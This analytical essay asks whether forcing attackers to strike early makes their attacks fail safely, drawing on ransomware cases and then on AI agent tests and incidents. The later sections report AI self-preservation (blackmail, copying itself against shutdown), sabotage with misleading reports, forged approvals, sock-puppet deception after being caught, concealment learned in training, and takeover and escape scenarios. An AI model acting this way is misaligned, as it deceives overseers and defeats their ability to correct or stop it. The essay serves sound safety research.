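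Professional responders' experience may also make early action look worse than it is, because victims tend to call them when something has gone wrong. Suppose 100 organisations block an intruder as soon as they find one, and the block works in 80 cases. If responders are called to all 20 failures but only five of the successes, 80% of the early blocks they see will have failed, although only 20% of all the blocks did. They may then warn everyone against a step that usually works.

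A simple comparison of outcomes after fast and slow responses wouldn't show which works better. Victims have more reason to rush when an intruder is already encrypting files, so fast responses would include many of the worst attacks. Slow responses would more often involve spies, who seldom destroy anything whatever the defenders do. A fair comparison would have to match victims by type of intruder and stage of attack, and count the data stolen while the defenders watched.

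## Does fast containment make an early strike fail safely?

An early strike fails safely if defenders stop it, or if the victim can repair the damage from backups. Fast containment has stopped several large attacks, including one in which software had already begun to destroy files on more than 100 machines. But it can't undo the theft of data an intruder has already copied, and the shutdown it requires can cost the victim more than £100 million.

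The outcomes of a strike fall into three grades:

- **Stopped:** The intruder encrypts and destroys nothing important.
- **Recoverable:** The intruder does damage, but the victim can restore its data from backups and repair or replace its equipment.
- **Irreversible:** The victim permanently loses data, or the intruder keeps a copy of it. Nobody can recall stolen data.

The grades cover systems and data but not lost business, which backups can't restore. Systems and data may also need separate grades, since defenders sometimes block the ransomware only after the intruder has copied customer records.

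Most of the intruders described below seem to have struck roughly when they planned to. An early strike should be easier to contain, because the intruder can reach fewer machines, but defenders may also have had less time to prepare.

### Co-op and Marks & Spencer

In April 2025 intruders broke into two British retailers, Co-op and Marks & Spencer (M&S). The same hackers claimed both attacks, so the two cases are easier to compare than most.

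On Friday 25 April an intruder posed as a Co-op employee and answered the security questions needed to reset the employee's account. The intruder began to misuse the account about an hour later. Within minutes, the company's software restricted the account and alerted the security team, Co-op's technology chief, Rob Elsey, told MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The team spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts, and by Sunday it had restricted remote access.

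These steps didn't remove the intruders' software. The following Thursday, something inside the network was trying to contact the attackers' servers, which is how ransomware often arrives. Co-op's defences blocked the addresses they recognised, but with about 4,000 connection attempts a minute, staff couldn't be sure of catching them all. Staff cut off all communication from the affected part of the network and rebuilt about 40 key systems while it was isolated. Service returned after about 14 days.

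The attackers largely confirmed this account. According to the BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'*, they said they had tried to infect Co-op with ransomware, and were angry that its staff took systems offline first. They also boasted of being in the network long before anyone noticed, which is hard to reconcile with Elsey's timeline.

It's unclear whether this was an early strike. The intruders probably knew that Co-op had noticed them, because staff had been locking their accounts. But they didn't try to fetch ransomware until six days after the first lockout, and a crew in a hurry would probably have tried sooner.

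M&S noticed the intruders on 19 April, two days after they got in. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the company's mix of old and new systems made it harder to stop an intruder from moving between them. M&S had not publicly confirmed a ransomware attack when the BBC reported on the case in May, although outside experts had long said it was one. Norman later said he believed that DragonForce, a ransomware operation, was involved. He also said the attackers had done most of the damage before M&S heard from them.

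| | Co-op | M&S |
|---|---|---|
| Time from entry to detection | About an hour | Two days |
| Ransomware | Blocked | Probably ran |
| Main disruption | About two weeks | Seven weeks without online clothing orders |
| Fall in customers' daily spending | 11% | 22% |
| Estimated loss of profit | £107 million | £300 million, before insurance |
| Customer data | Stolen | Stolen |

The seven-week figure comes from Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026), and the spending figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*. The spending figures cover different periods, the first 30 days at Co-op and the whole online shopping outage at M&S.

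M&S made its £300 million estimate while it was still recovering, but its accounts suggest that the estimate was about right. In its *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026), adjusted profit fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million. The £671.4 million includes £100 million from insurers, without which the fall would have been about £310 million. M&S also spent £131.3 million on the incident, which it left out of adjusted profit. Other things affected its profits that year, so the attack did not cause all of the fall.

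Co-op's faster response probably explains part of the difference. But Co-op had also divided its network into separate zones, which kept its payment systems and online shop out of the attack. M&S sold a third of its clothing and homeware online, so it had more to lose from a long interruption. Separating the effect of speed from the effect of network design would require comparing many such pairs of companies.

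Co-op's containment saved its systems but not its data. The BBC reported that the company first told the public it had no evidence that the attackers had customer data, then later admitted the theft. The attackers had taken personal details of all 6.5 million members, according to City AM's *Co-op takes £126m knock from cyber attack as boss quits* (2026). In the grades above, the attack on Co-op's systems counts as stopped and the loss of its data as irreversible.

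### Waiting for a planned attack

Defenders can also succeed without acting immediately if they are ready when the strike comes. In 2019 an IBM client noticed traffic between its network and an address that IBM linked to malicious activity. In *The day MegaCortex ransomware mayhem was averted*, DeFir and Kessem describe how IBM's responders installed monitoring software, found more infected machines and listed the accounts the attackers had taken over. The attackers already had privileged access and were preparing to release MegaCortex ransomware on more than 20,000 devices.

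The attack began a few days later, on a Saturday, at a time the attackers had set in advance. They deployed the ransomware by hand, in batches. DeFir and Kessem write that the early alert and preparation made rapid containment possible and averted the attack. They advise teams in this position to hide the discovery until they are ready to act.

The attackers kept to their timetable, so they probably hadn't realised that anyone had noticed them. The case supports secrecy followed by fast containment, but it doesn't show what would have happened if a clumsy password reset had made them strike on the Wednesday. It is also a success story from a company that sells incident response, and DeFir and Kessem don't say how many devices the ransomware reached before the responders stopped it.

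Cisco Talos, another firm's response team, looked back at the intrusions it handled from January 2023 to June 2025 that had the usual signs of coming ransomware but ended without widespread encryption. It judged which measures had made the difference:

| What Talos credited | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Calling in Talos within a day or two | About a third |
| Acting within two hours of a security alert | Almost a third |
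| A warning from the US government or a supplier | Almost 15% |
| Security software that blocked or quarantined malware | Over 10% |
| Restrictions on what accounts could do | 9% |

The defenders succeeded in every case in this sample, so we can't tell from the shares how much each measure helps. Suppose staff acted within two hours in 30% of the averted attacks. Speed made no difference if they also acted that quickly in 30% of the attacks that ended in encryption, but it made a large difference if they did so in only 5% of them. Talos says it saw numerous attacks go further because the victim called late, but it doesn't give a count, and it had an obvious interest in the top row.

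Talos acknowledges that a few of these intruders may have been brokers, who break in and sell the access to others rather than encrypting anything themselves. Stopping a broker is still useful, but it is a weaker test of fast containment than stopping a crew that is ready to strike.

### How often do defenders stop ransomware?

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026*, a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year, found that victims stopped 41% of attacks before encryption, down from 44% in the 2025 survey. The latest results roughly match the three grades.

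| Outcome | Share of attacks | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before encryption | 41% | Stopped |
| Data encrypted, no theft reported | 40% | Usually recoverable |
| Data encrypted and stolen | 16% | Irreversible |
| Extortion without encryption | 2% | Probably irreversible |

Two-thirds of the organisations whose data the attackers encrypted used backups to recover, and 48% paid the ransom and got data back, with some doing both. Only 2% got nothing back. Recovery cost an average of $1.7 million, not counting any ransom.

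The survey probably understates theft, since its figure of about 18% is far below the 77% in Mandiant's 2025 cases. The two sets of victims differ, and Mandiant's figure includes suspected theft, but many victims without good logs may not know what an intruder took. An attack like the one on Co-op could also appear in the top row of the table, because the attackers never encrypted anything.

An early warning does not reliably prevent encryption. About 61% of surveyed victims said their firewall had identified the attack before the ransomware ran, but the attackers still encrypted data in half of those cases. They encrypted data in 71% of cases where the firewall missed the attack entirely. Organisations whose firewalls raise early alarms may have better defences in general, so the alarm itself may account for less than the full 21-percentage-point difference. The survey figures don't show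 how quickly staff responded to the alarm or whether the intruder knew about it.

Larger organisations did better, with those of 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopping 46% of attacks and those of 100 to 250 stopping 34%. Sophos surveyed only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, which excludes corner shops and companies as large as M&S. The results look better than they should because the survey leaves out businesses that an attack destroyed, but it also misses successes where defenders removed an intruder before anybody recognised a ransomware attack.

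CISA tries to improve these odds by using tips from security researchers and companies to warn organisations that an intruder in their network is preparing a ransomware attack. According to DeGrazia in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, most warnings go out on the day of the tip and some within an hour, though some recipients suspect a scam. CISA sent over 1,200 warnings in 2023 and over 2,100 in 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and the total since late 2022 had reached 4,300 by August 2025.

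CISA has published no success rate alongside these totals. After the first 60 or so warnings of 2023, it said only that many recipients had dealt with the intrusion before encryption or theft. It later estimated that the programme had prevented more than $9 billion in damage, or about $2.1 million per warning. That is more than the average recovery cost in Sophos' survey, so CISA must have assumed that nearly every warning prevented an attack, unless the warned organisations faced unusually expensive ones. The programme also can't help victims if no researcher has spotted the intruder. Its future became less certain in December 2025, when the only employee who sent the warnings resigned, though CISA says the programme continues.

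### Sabotage at Polish energy sites

Extortionists usually want their victims to be able to recover, because they are selling the recovery. Saboteurs don't, so an attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 is a harder test of containment. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national response team, describes an attack on a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attacker had stolen the plant's entire account database and could send a program to every Windows machine in the network at once, and it used this access to distribute a wiper.

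The plant's antivirus software did not detect the wiper, but a second security program did, because it monitored decoy files that no legitimate program should change. When the wiper began to overwrite them, the second program blocked it, probably faster than people could have. By then the wiper was already running on more than 100 machines, and the block stopped it from overwriting any more of their data.

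The security program had stopped the wiper but had not cut off the attacker. Later that day, the attacker tried a slightly altered version, which also failed. The attacker also started a server from a small separate operating system and overwrote parts of the attached disks with random data. This method avoids security software installed on the server's usual system, because that system isn't running. CERT Polska found traces of permanent destruction on at least one server's disks, so the destroyed data can't be recovered unless the plant had copies.

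Containment did little at the 30 or more wind and solar farms that the attacker hit on the same day. The attacker loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, deleted files from others and reset communications equipment. The grid operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. Many of the devices still had their default passwords. At some sites the control-room computers had different passwords, and the attacker failed to log in and did not damage them.

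In August 2026 CERT Polska described a third target, a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* gives roughly this sequence:

- **5:30 a.m.:** The attacker became active in the plant's network.
- **7:00 a.m.:** The attack on the control systems stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system.
- **7:30 a.m.:** Staff began to recover the systems.
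- **10:10 a.m.:** The attacker's activity in the plant ended.

The attacker had switched controllers off and locked them with a password. Staff reset them to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers kept their heat. The staff thought contractors working at the plant had made a mistake, so they weren't trying to contain an intruder. The outage was short because the plant had backups and its operators reacted quickly. However, the attacker stayed connected for another two hours and 40 minutes and might have been able to stop the controllers again.

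The attacks hit three kinds of site on one day, after months of access to the larger plant, so they were almost certainly planned and not a reaction to discovery. They are still useful evidence about early strikes because they show that an attacker who keeps access after a failed attempt can try again by another route.

### The cost of shutting down

Containment can do more harm than the intruder. Co-op (2026) attributed losses of £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit to its own "protective action". The attackers gloated about those losses. A saboteur who wanted only to disrupt a company might be satisfied with provoking a shutdown.

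Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker, suffered a much more expensive stoppage. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), published on 2 September, said the company had proactively shut down its systems, which had severely disrupted production and sales. At that stage, JLR had found no evidence that anyone had stolen customer data. It began restarting its factories in phases on 8 October (JLR, 2025). The company lost £485 million in the three months to September, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, according to The Record's *Cyberattack leaves Jaguar Land Rover short of £680 million*.

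The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit group, estimated that the JLR hack cost the British economy about £1.9 billion. Lost output at JLR and its suppliers made up the vast majority of that, according to DW, and the hack affected more than 5,000 organisations. The estimate is based on public data about finances, sales and suppliers rather than JLR's operational records, according to Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025).

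Most of the harm therefore came from factories standing idle after JLR ordered a shutdown. The shutdown shouldn't be blamed for all of it, because the factories might have stopped anyway if the intruders had already damaged the systems that ran them or had gone on to encrypt them. JLR's public statements don't settle whether that would have happened.

Whether a shutdown is worth its cost depends on how likely the attack is to succeed without it. Suppose that a completed attack would have cost Co-op £300 million, M&S's estimate of its own losses, and that a £107 million shutdown was certain to prevent it. The shutdown would then be worth its cost if the attack otherwise had more than about a 36% chance of succeeding. Co-op's intruders had reached some of its main controllers and were apparently trying to fetch ransomware, so the chance was probably higher than that. For a vague alert with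 a 5% chance of leading to such an attack, the expected saving would be only £15 million, and the same shutdown would be a bad mistake. These estimates are crude because the companies differ and M&S's losses include the cost of systems it switched off itself.

Dividing a network into zones makes containment easier and less disruptive. Co-op could cut off one zone while its shops stayed open and took payments, although its depots had to go back to paper. JLR shut down everything. A company that can isolate a small part of its network can justify acting on weaker evidence, and so can act sooner.

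### What makes the difference

Backups do the most to keep damage recoverable, provided the intruder can't reach them. The smaller Polish plant recovered while its attacker was still connected, whereas Code Spaces went out of business after its intruder deleted its backups. In the decision model, backups reduce the harm a successful strike does to the victim, but they don't change r, the share of the intruder's plan that is ready, or s, the chance that a strike succeeds.

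Limiting account privileges reduces the number of machines that an early strike can hit. The Polish computers with their own passwords escaped damage, and Talos describes an intruder who took over an account but couldn't use it to reach the most important servers. Defenders can still contain a strike without such limits. In the MegaCortex case and at the larger Polish plant, the attackers already had very powerful accounts, but defenders stopped most of the destruction.

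Faster isolation lowers s, and speed matters most at the moment of the strike. Co-op reacted within minutes of the first misuse, but its systems were still in danger six days later, until staff cut off the affected zone. IBM's responders took days to prepare, then acted quickly when the ransomware arrived. Locking accounts one after another warns the intruder without removing its ability to strike, though it may look fast.

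Forcing an intruder to act early can save the victim's systems and still leave the intruder with the data. To encrypt a whole network, a crew has to spread widely and find the backups, so interrupting it early can prevent most of the damage. Copying a customer database, however, may take only a single account and a few hours.

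## What have AI systems done when caught or facing shutdown?

AI agents, language models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can also misuse their access. When caught, they have mostly hidden or denied what they did, or stopped when somebody clearly told them to. The main published tests and incidents include no clear case of an agent rushing to finish an attack because somebody had noticed it. Most of the evidence comes from staged tests, and only one well-documented real-world incident shows an agent reacting to a person who had caught it.

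### Tests that threaten a model with shutdown

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed models from several developers in simulated companies. The models had harmless assigned goals and could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. The company then either planned to replace the model with a newer version or changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. They often disobeyed direct orders not to do so.

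Blackmail rates for five models from five companies ranged from 79% to 96%, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Blackmail most resembles an intruder digging in, since it was a way for the model to keep its position. But the threat of replacement can't explain all the misconduct, because the researchers also tested for leaks in a scenario that didn't threaten the model.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up partly by Anthropic staff, reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress in reducing blackmail in the original tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, normally has a blackmail rate of 0% in the original scenario.

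The follow-up includes a simulated shutdown of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Although its instructions said to comply gracefully, the agent copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make more copies. When its operator told it to remove the backup, it took down the public request and secretly made another copy, much like a human intruder who adds a hidden login before a clean-up. Lynch and colleagues don't give a rate for this behaviour.

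Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in September 2025 that several models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explained this better than self-preservation did, according to a replication project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. A model told to finish a task may not treat an order to allow shutdown as more important. In a similar test with a robot, which Palisade Research reported in February 2026, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulated trials but didn't end it, so ambiguity probably explains only some of the behaviour.

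Models may also resist the shutdown of other models. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes research in which models used deception to try to prevent it.

### Hiding and confessing in staged tests

Lynch and colleagues also tested what models do when they object to their work. In a fictional AI laboratory, an agent had argued against an experiment it thought would harm another model. The project leader overruled the agent and restricted where it could post. In one run, the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, secretly changed the data so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well.

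Maya, played by another AI model, then asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had left anything out. Gemini had given a misleading answer to a general request for a summary, but it admitted the change when asked these specific questions. It later wrote that it "actively hid my actions to avoid detection" and had confessed only because her questions made it impossible to lie by omission.

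The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 runs and openly in eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten never did in a combined 200 runs. Those ten often blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they told the team.

A model that confesses may still be pursuing its goal. In another run, Maya caught Gemini by comparing files. Gemini planned in its reasoning (the text a model writes before it acts) to admit everything because the resulting investigation would probably halt the experiment.

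Gemini also covered its tracks in a simulated job as a cybersecurity agent. It had read that a coming review might restrict its autonomy. It made unauthorised changes, forged its manager's approval, and deleted files after learning that it could lose the right to edit the system for such changes. That timing makes the deletions look more like a reaction than a habit, but this too is a single simulated case.

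### The agent that a student caught

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested seven models on hacking exercises, with internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

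In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly available network scanner. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the code and posted a warning. According to Reuters (2026), the agent used a fake account to reply that the code was harmless, then created a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to agree with the first. Demir began to doubt himself, but he stood by his warning after checking the code with Anthropic's own Claude chatbot. The scanner's creator rejected the update.

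AISI found that after the public challenge, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity so it could continue. *UK Cyber Test*, an account by the software security company Socket, reports that the agent also said the malware had been left in by accident during development.

This is good evidence that the agent was hiding in response to being discovered. It had used a false identity from the start, but it then denied Demir's specific accusation and made edits that removed what he had pointed out. Its operators had never told it to deceive anyone. However, AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the situation was a test.

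Demir could get the code rejected but couldn't switch the agent off. Only AISI's staff could do that. They noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and they ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI found no attempt by any agent to break out of its test machine or attack the institute's own systems. The agents may not have known that anyone was about to stop them, so the incident is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a slower shutdown.

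### Break-ins that nobody challenged

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic found reckless behaviour and biased reasoning about whether the systems were real, but no attempt to conceal evidence.

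That finding doesn't conflict with AISI's, even though one of the four incidents also involved Mythos 5. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching old transcripts, and nobody had confronted the models during the runs. The four incidents therefore show that these models did not routinely cover their tracks, but not what they would have done if a victim had accused them.

Two of the models broke into third-party systems after losing access to their assigned target. An internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, reached the public internet and broke into the systems of unrelated organisations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and it broke into a third party's machine. No defender had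 evicted either model, but both found another route after losing access, like the spies who returned to the US think tank.

Anthropic had already reported some concealment in the system card, or safety assessment, that it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. One version got an exact answer by a prohibited method and reasoned that its submission shouldn't look too accurate. Another kept its unauthorised edits out of the record of changes. In both cases, nobody had yet noticed what the model was hiding.

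In a third case, an automatic check blocked the model from running a program with extra privileges. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to disguise the same request, and the check blocked it again.

Anthropic found no clear case of concealment in the final version. The low rate for earlier versions is a share of all their interactions, and in most of those they had nothing to hide, so it doesn't show how often a model that has broken a rule will conceal it. For example, a model that knowingly broke a rule in one interaction in 50,000 and hid it in one in 100,000 would be hiding half of its violations.

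### What makes a model stop?

Anthropic restarted its models from points in the transcripts of the break-ins and changed what they saw next. These replays are staged tests that begin with real events. The table shows how often the model stopped or left the real target alone.

| Model | What researchers added | Stopped or stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets, just before its next action | 90% |
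| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the target that access was not permitted | 77% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | 100% |

The notice had a much larger effect on Opus 4.7 than the honeypot banners had on human intruders, most of whom stayed on the machine. But the human intruders had guessed a password, so they must have known they had no permission. Opus 4.7 usually claimed to have permission, so the notice may have corrected a mistaken belief rather than just adding a threat of punishment, as the banners did.

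Questions stopped the models less reliably than instructions did. Mythos 5 sometimes admitted a small chance that it was harming real systems. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. The internal research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not attack a target it knew to be real. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task, usually after arguing that its targets were simulated.

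Opus 4.7 was easier to correct by questioning. It initially claimed to have authorisation in 75% of answers, but when asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it did not have permission.

In the original incident, the internal research model stopped attacking when it recognised the name of a real company. This may have been luck. In replays from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 57% chance of still attacking after 100. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and a model that keeps going at first might never stop.

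Researchers told the same model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Some of the damage in the real incidents might therefore have happened because a persistent model had no permitted way to quit.

Mythos 5 also pulled back from more extensive hacking in AISI's tests, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*. In a simulation of its break-in, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

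### Hurrying and doing damage

The closest example of an early strike came in a simulated cybersecurity job, where Gemini made unauthorised changes after reading about the coming review. But its manager had also just told it to deploy whatever it thought would make the company harder to attack, so it might have made the same changes without a review.

Opus 4.7 did real damage when it deleted a user's account at the company it had broken into, but nobody had noticed the intrusion, so the deletion wasn't a response to being caught. An incident involving a different kind of agent looks more like retaliation. Lynch and colleagues write that after a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. However, he hadn't caught the agent breaking into anything, and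 the attack harmed his reputation rather than any system.

Most of these agents had little to gain from destroying systems, because they needed working systems to finish their tasks. The tests also weren't designed to find early attacks, since none gave a model a half-prepared attack and then let it learn that defenders had noticed.

### Did the models think it was a test?

Critics can object that the scenarios are contrived and that models may recognise them as tests. Lynch and colleagues accept much of this. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios around particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their rates don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use or which developer's models are safest.

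In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the sabotage scenario might be a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12, and in four of the eight where it didn't mention a test. The difference is too small to show that suspicion affected its behaviour. A model can also suspect a test without saying so. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested.

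A model that suspects it is being tested might behave worse or better than it otherwise would. If it takes the scenario for fiction, it might play the villain, which would make the results too alarming. It might also behave well because it suspects it is being graded. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so at least some of its good behaviour seems to depend on recognising the test.

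The real incidents also weaken the objection because a model can mistake reality for a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the real internet was a simulation. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to its attack, evidence that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which it said they were real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, with or without that evidence. It avoided that line of attack only when told outright that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

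### Concealment learned in training

A model can also learn to hide misconduct before anyone catches it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), concern reward hacking, which is using a shortcut to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

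| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | – | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | – | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

As training went on, the model mentioned hacking less in its reasoning while apparently doing it more. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the training pressure on its reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

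Training makes behaviour that scores well more likely and behaviour that scores badly less likely. Suppose a model takes the same shortcut in two attempts but mentions it in only one. If the mention lowers the score, training reinforces the attempt that left it out. Over thousands of attempts, the model learns to take the shortcut without mentioning it. It doesn't have to realise that it has been noticed or decide to cover anything up.

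Mythos 5 edited its posts after a student challenged it, whereas the model in Google's run hid its shortcuts from the start, much as a ransomware crew clears logs on every job. Routine concealment would be harder to spot, because investigators could not look for a change in behaviour after the model learned it had been noticed.

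## Would forcing an AI takeover attempt early make it fail safely?

Some researchers hope that good defences could push a hostile AI into attacking before it is ready, while people can still stop it. They have in mind a takeover attempt, in which an AI tries to seize lasting control from its developers or from humanity as a whole. The argument has four steps:

1. Hardened targets take longer to attack, so the AI has to prepare for longer.
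2. Longer preparation gives people more chances to discover the AI's plan.
3. An AI that expects discovery either acts early or gives up.
4. An early attempt is weaker, so people can contain it, and it warns everyone else.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, described a version of this argument to 80,000 Hours in 2025. He hoped to put AIs in a position where they must either act aggressively early or keep doing useful work for people. If they acted early, developers might catch them, study what had happened and use it to show others the danger. AIs would be under pressure to act because safety measures would improve over time, reducing their chance of success. Greenblatt added that their chance of success could instead rise if AI capabilities grew faster than safety measures improved.

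### Would a capable AI simply wait?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that a weak AI may want to look friendly so that programmers have less reason to shut it down or change its goals. Once it can resist them, it no longer has to pretend. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly gets complicated. If he is right, a deceptive AI should slip up early.

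Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that it would. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", because they think an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. But a review in Lawfare points out that they haven't settled what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, notes that the classic arguments about AI takeover rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh the risks of acting, much as a human intruder does.

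AIs might also attempt a takeover early without anyone forcing them to. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, an essay named after a video-game player who charged in too soon, predicts that flawed AIs will attack prematurely and so ruin the plans of more intelligent ones. This is plausible because the first AIs to try would tend to be those that most overestimated their chances. But that also means we would learn little from their failures about AIs with better judgement.

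In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said that if AIs kept hacking their developer's systems to raise their own scores, the developer would harden the systems and train the AIs to stop. He said this might select for more patient AIs with longer-term plans. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that smaller disasters costing billions of dollars would come first, and he expected society to respond to them.

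### What human intruders suggest

Evidence that hardening lengthens preparation is mixed. Barriers do obstruct intruders, as Co-op's network zones did. But ransomware crews don't seem to have prepared for longer in response to better defences. Secureworks found that they became much faster, and thought they had turned to simpler operations. An AI might also look for an easier target instead of spending longer on a hard one.

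Preparing for longer raises an intruder's risk of discovery unless the intruder also becomes quieter. With a 2% chance of discovery each day, the total risk is 18% over ten days and 87% over 100 days. If the slower intruder cuts the daily chance to 0.2%, the risk over 100 days falls to 18%. Some spies work this quietly, as the long BRICKSTORM intrusions show. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its developers') before it gained control.

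There is little evidence that intruders who expect discovery attack early. In the honeypot experiments, warnings did not make attacks come measurably sooner. Duqu's operators left, while the spies in Barracuda's email gateways worked to keep their access. The Akhter brothers attacked as soon as their employer fired them, but by then they had nothing to gain by waiting. The argument for forcing early attempts includes only two options for an AI, acting or giving up, but many human intruders hid instead.

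Defenders can contain an attack, as they did when they blocked ransomware at Co-op and a wiper at the larger Polish heating plant. But neither attack was clearly premature, so these cases don't show how much weaker an early attack would be. Co-op's attackers also kept the data they had stolen, and an AI that failed to take over might keep something that people could not get back.

### How an AI differs from a human intruder

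A hacker who gives up usually keeps something of value, such as tools and anonymity. An AI may keep nothing if its developer is about to delete it or retrain it to have different goals, which makes an early strike more likely. Threats of punishment may not deter it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI that already expects people to turn it off has little more to fear from further sanctions.

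Some AIs might be able to leave by copying themselves to outside computers. When a human intruder leaves, the victim is usually safer, at least for a while. But an escaped AI could keep preparing for a takeover where its developer can't watch it or switch it off, so defenders should treat an escape as a failure of containment.

An AI also has limited time even if nobody suspects it, because developers regularly replace their models. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris argue in *Making deals with early schemers* (Redwood Research, 2025) that an early misaligned AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. This gives the AI another reason to act soon if its successors are likely to have different goals, but it can wait and help them if they are likely to share its own.

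An early takeover attempt is less likely to fail safely if the AI moves fast. Co-op's staff had six days to decide to cut off part of their network, but an AI that could finish its attack in an hour would leave no time for such a decision. Defenders can automate some of their response, as the larger Polish plant did, but they would also need a working off switch. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that a remote switch for robots would have to resist tampering by very clever AIs and still receive a signal that the AIs could not block, which he called an awkward combination.

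Many copies of the same AI may be running at once. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt described a takeover in which one AI starts and the others decide it is a good time to join, so an attempt that looked small could become very large within minutes. Copies can already cooperate in secret to some extent. Patel described an OpenAI disclosure that its internal AIs had hacked a software package manager and used it to pass each other notes that helped them do well in evaluations. Staff took more than a month to notice.

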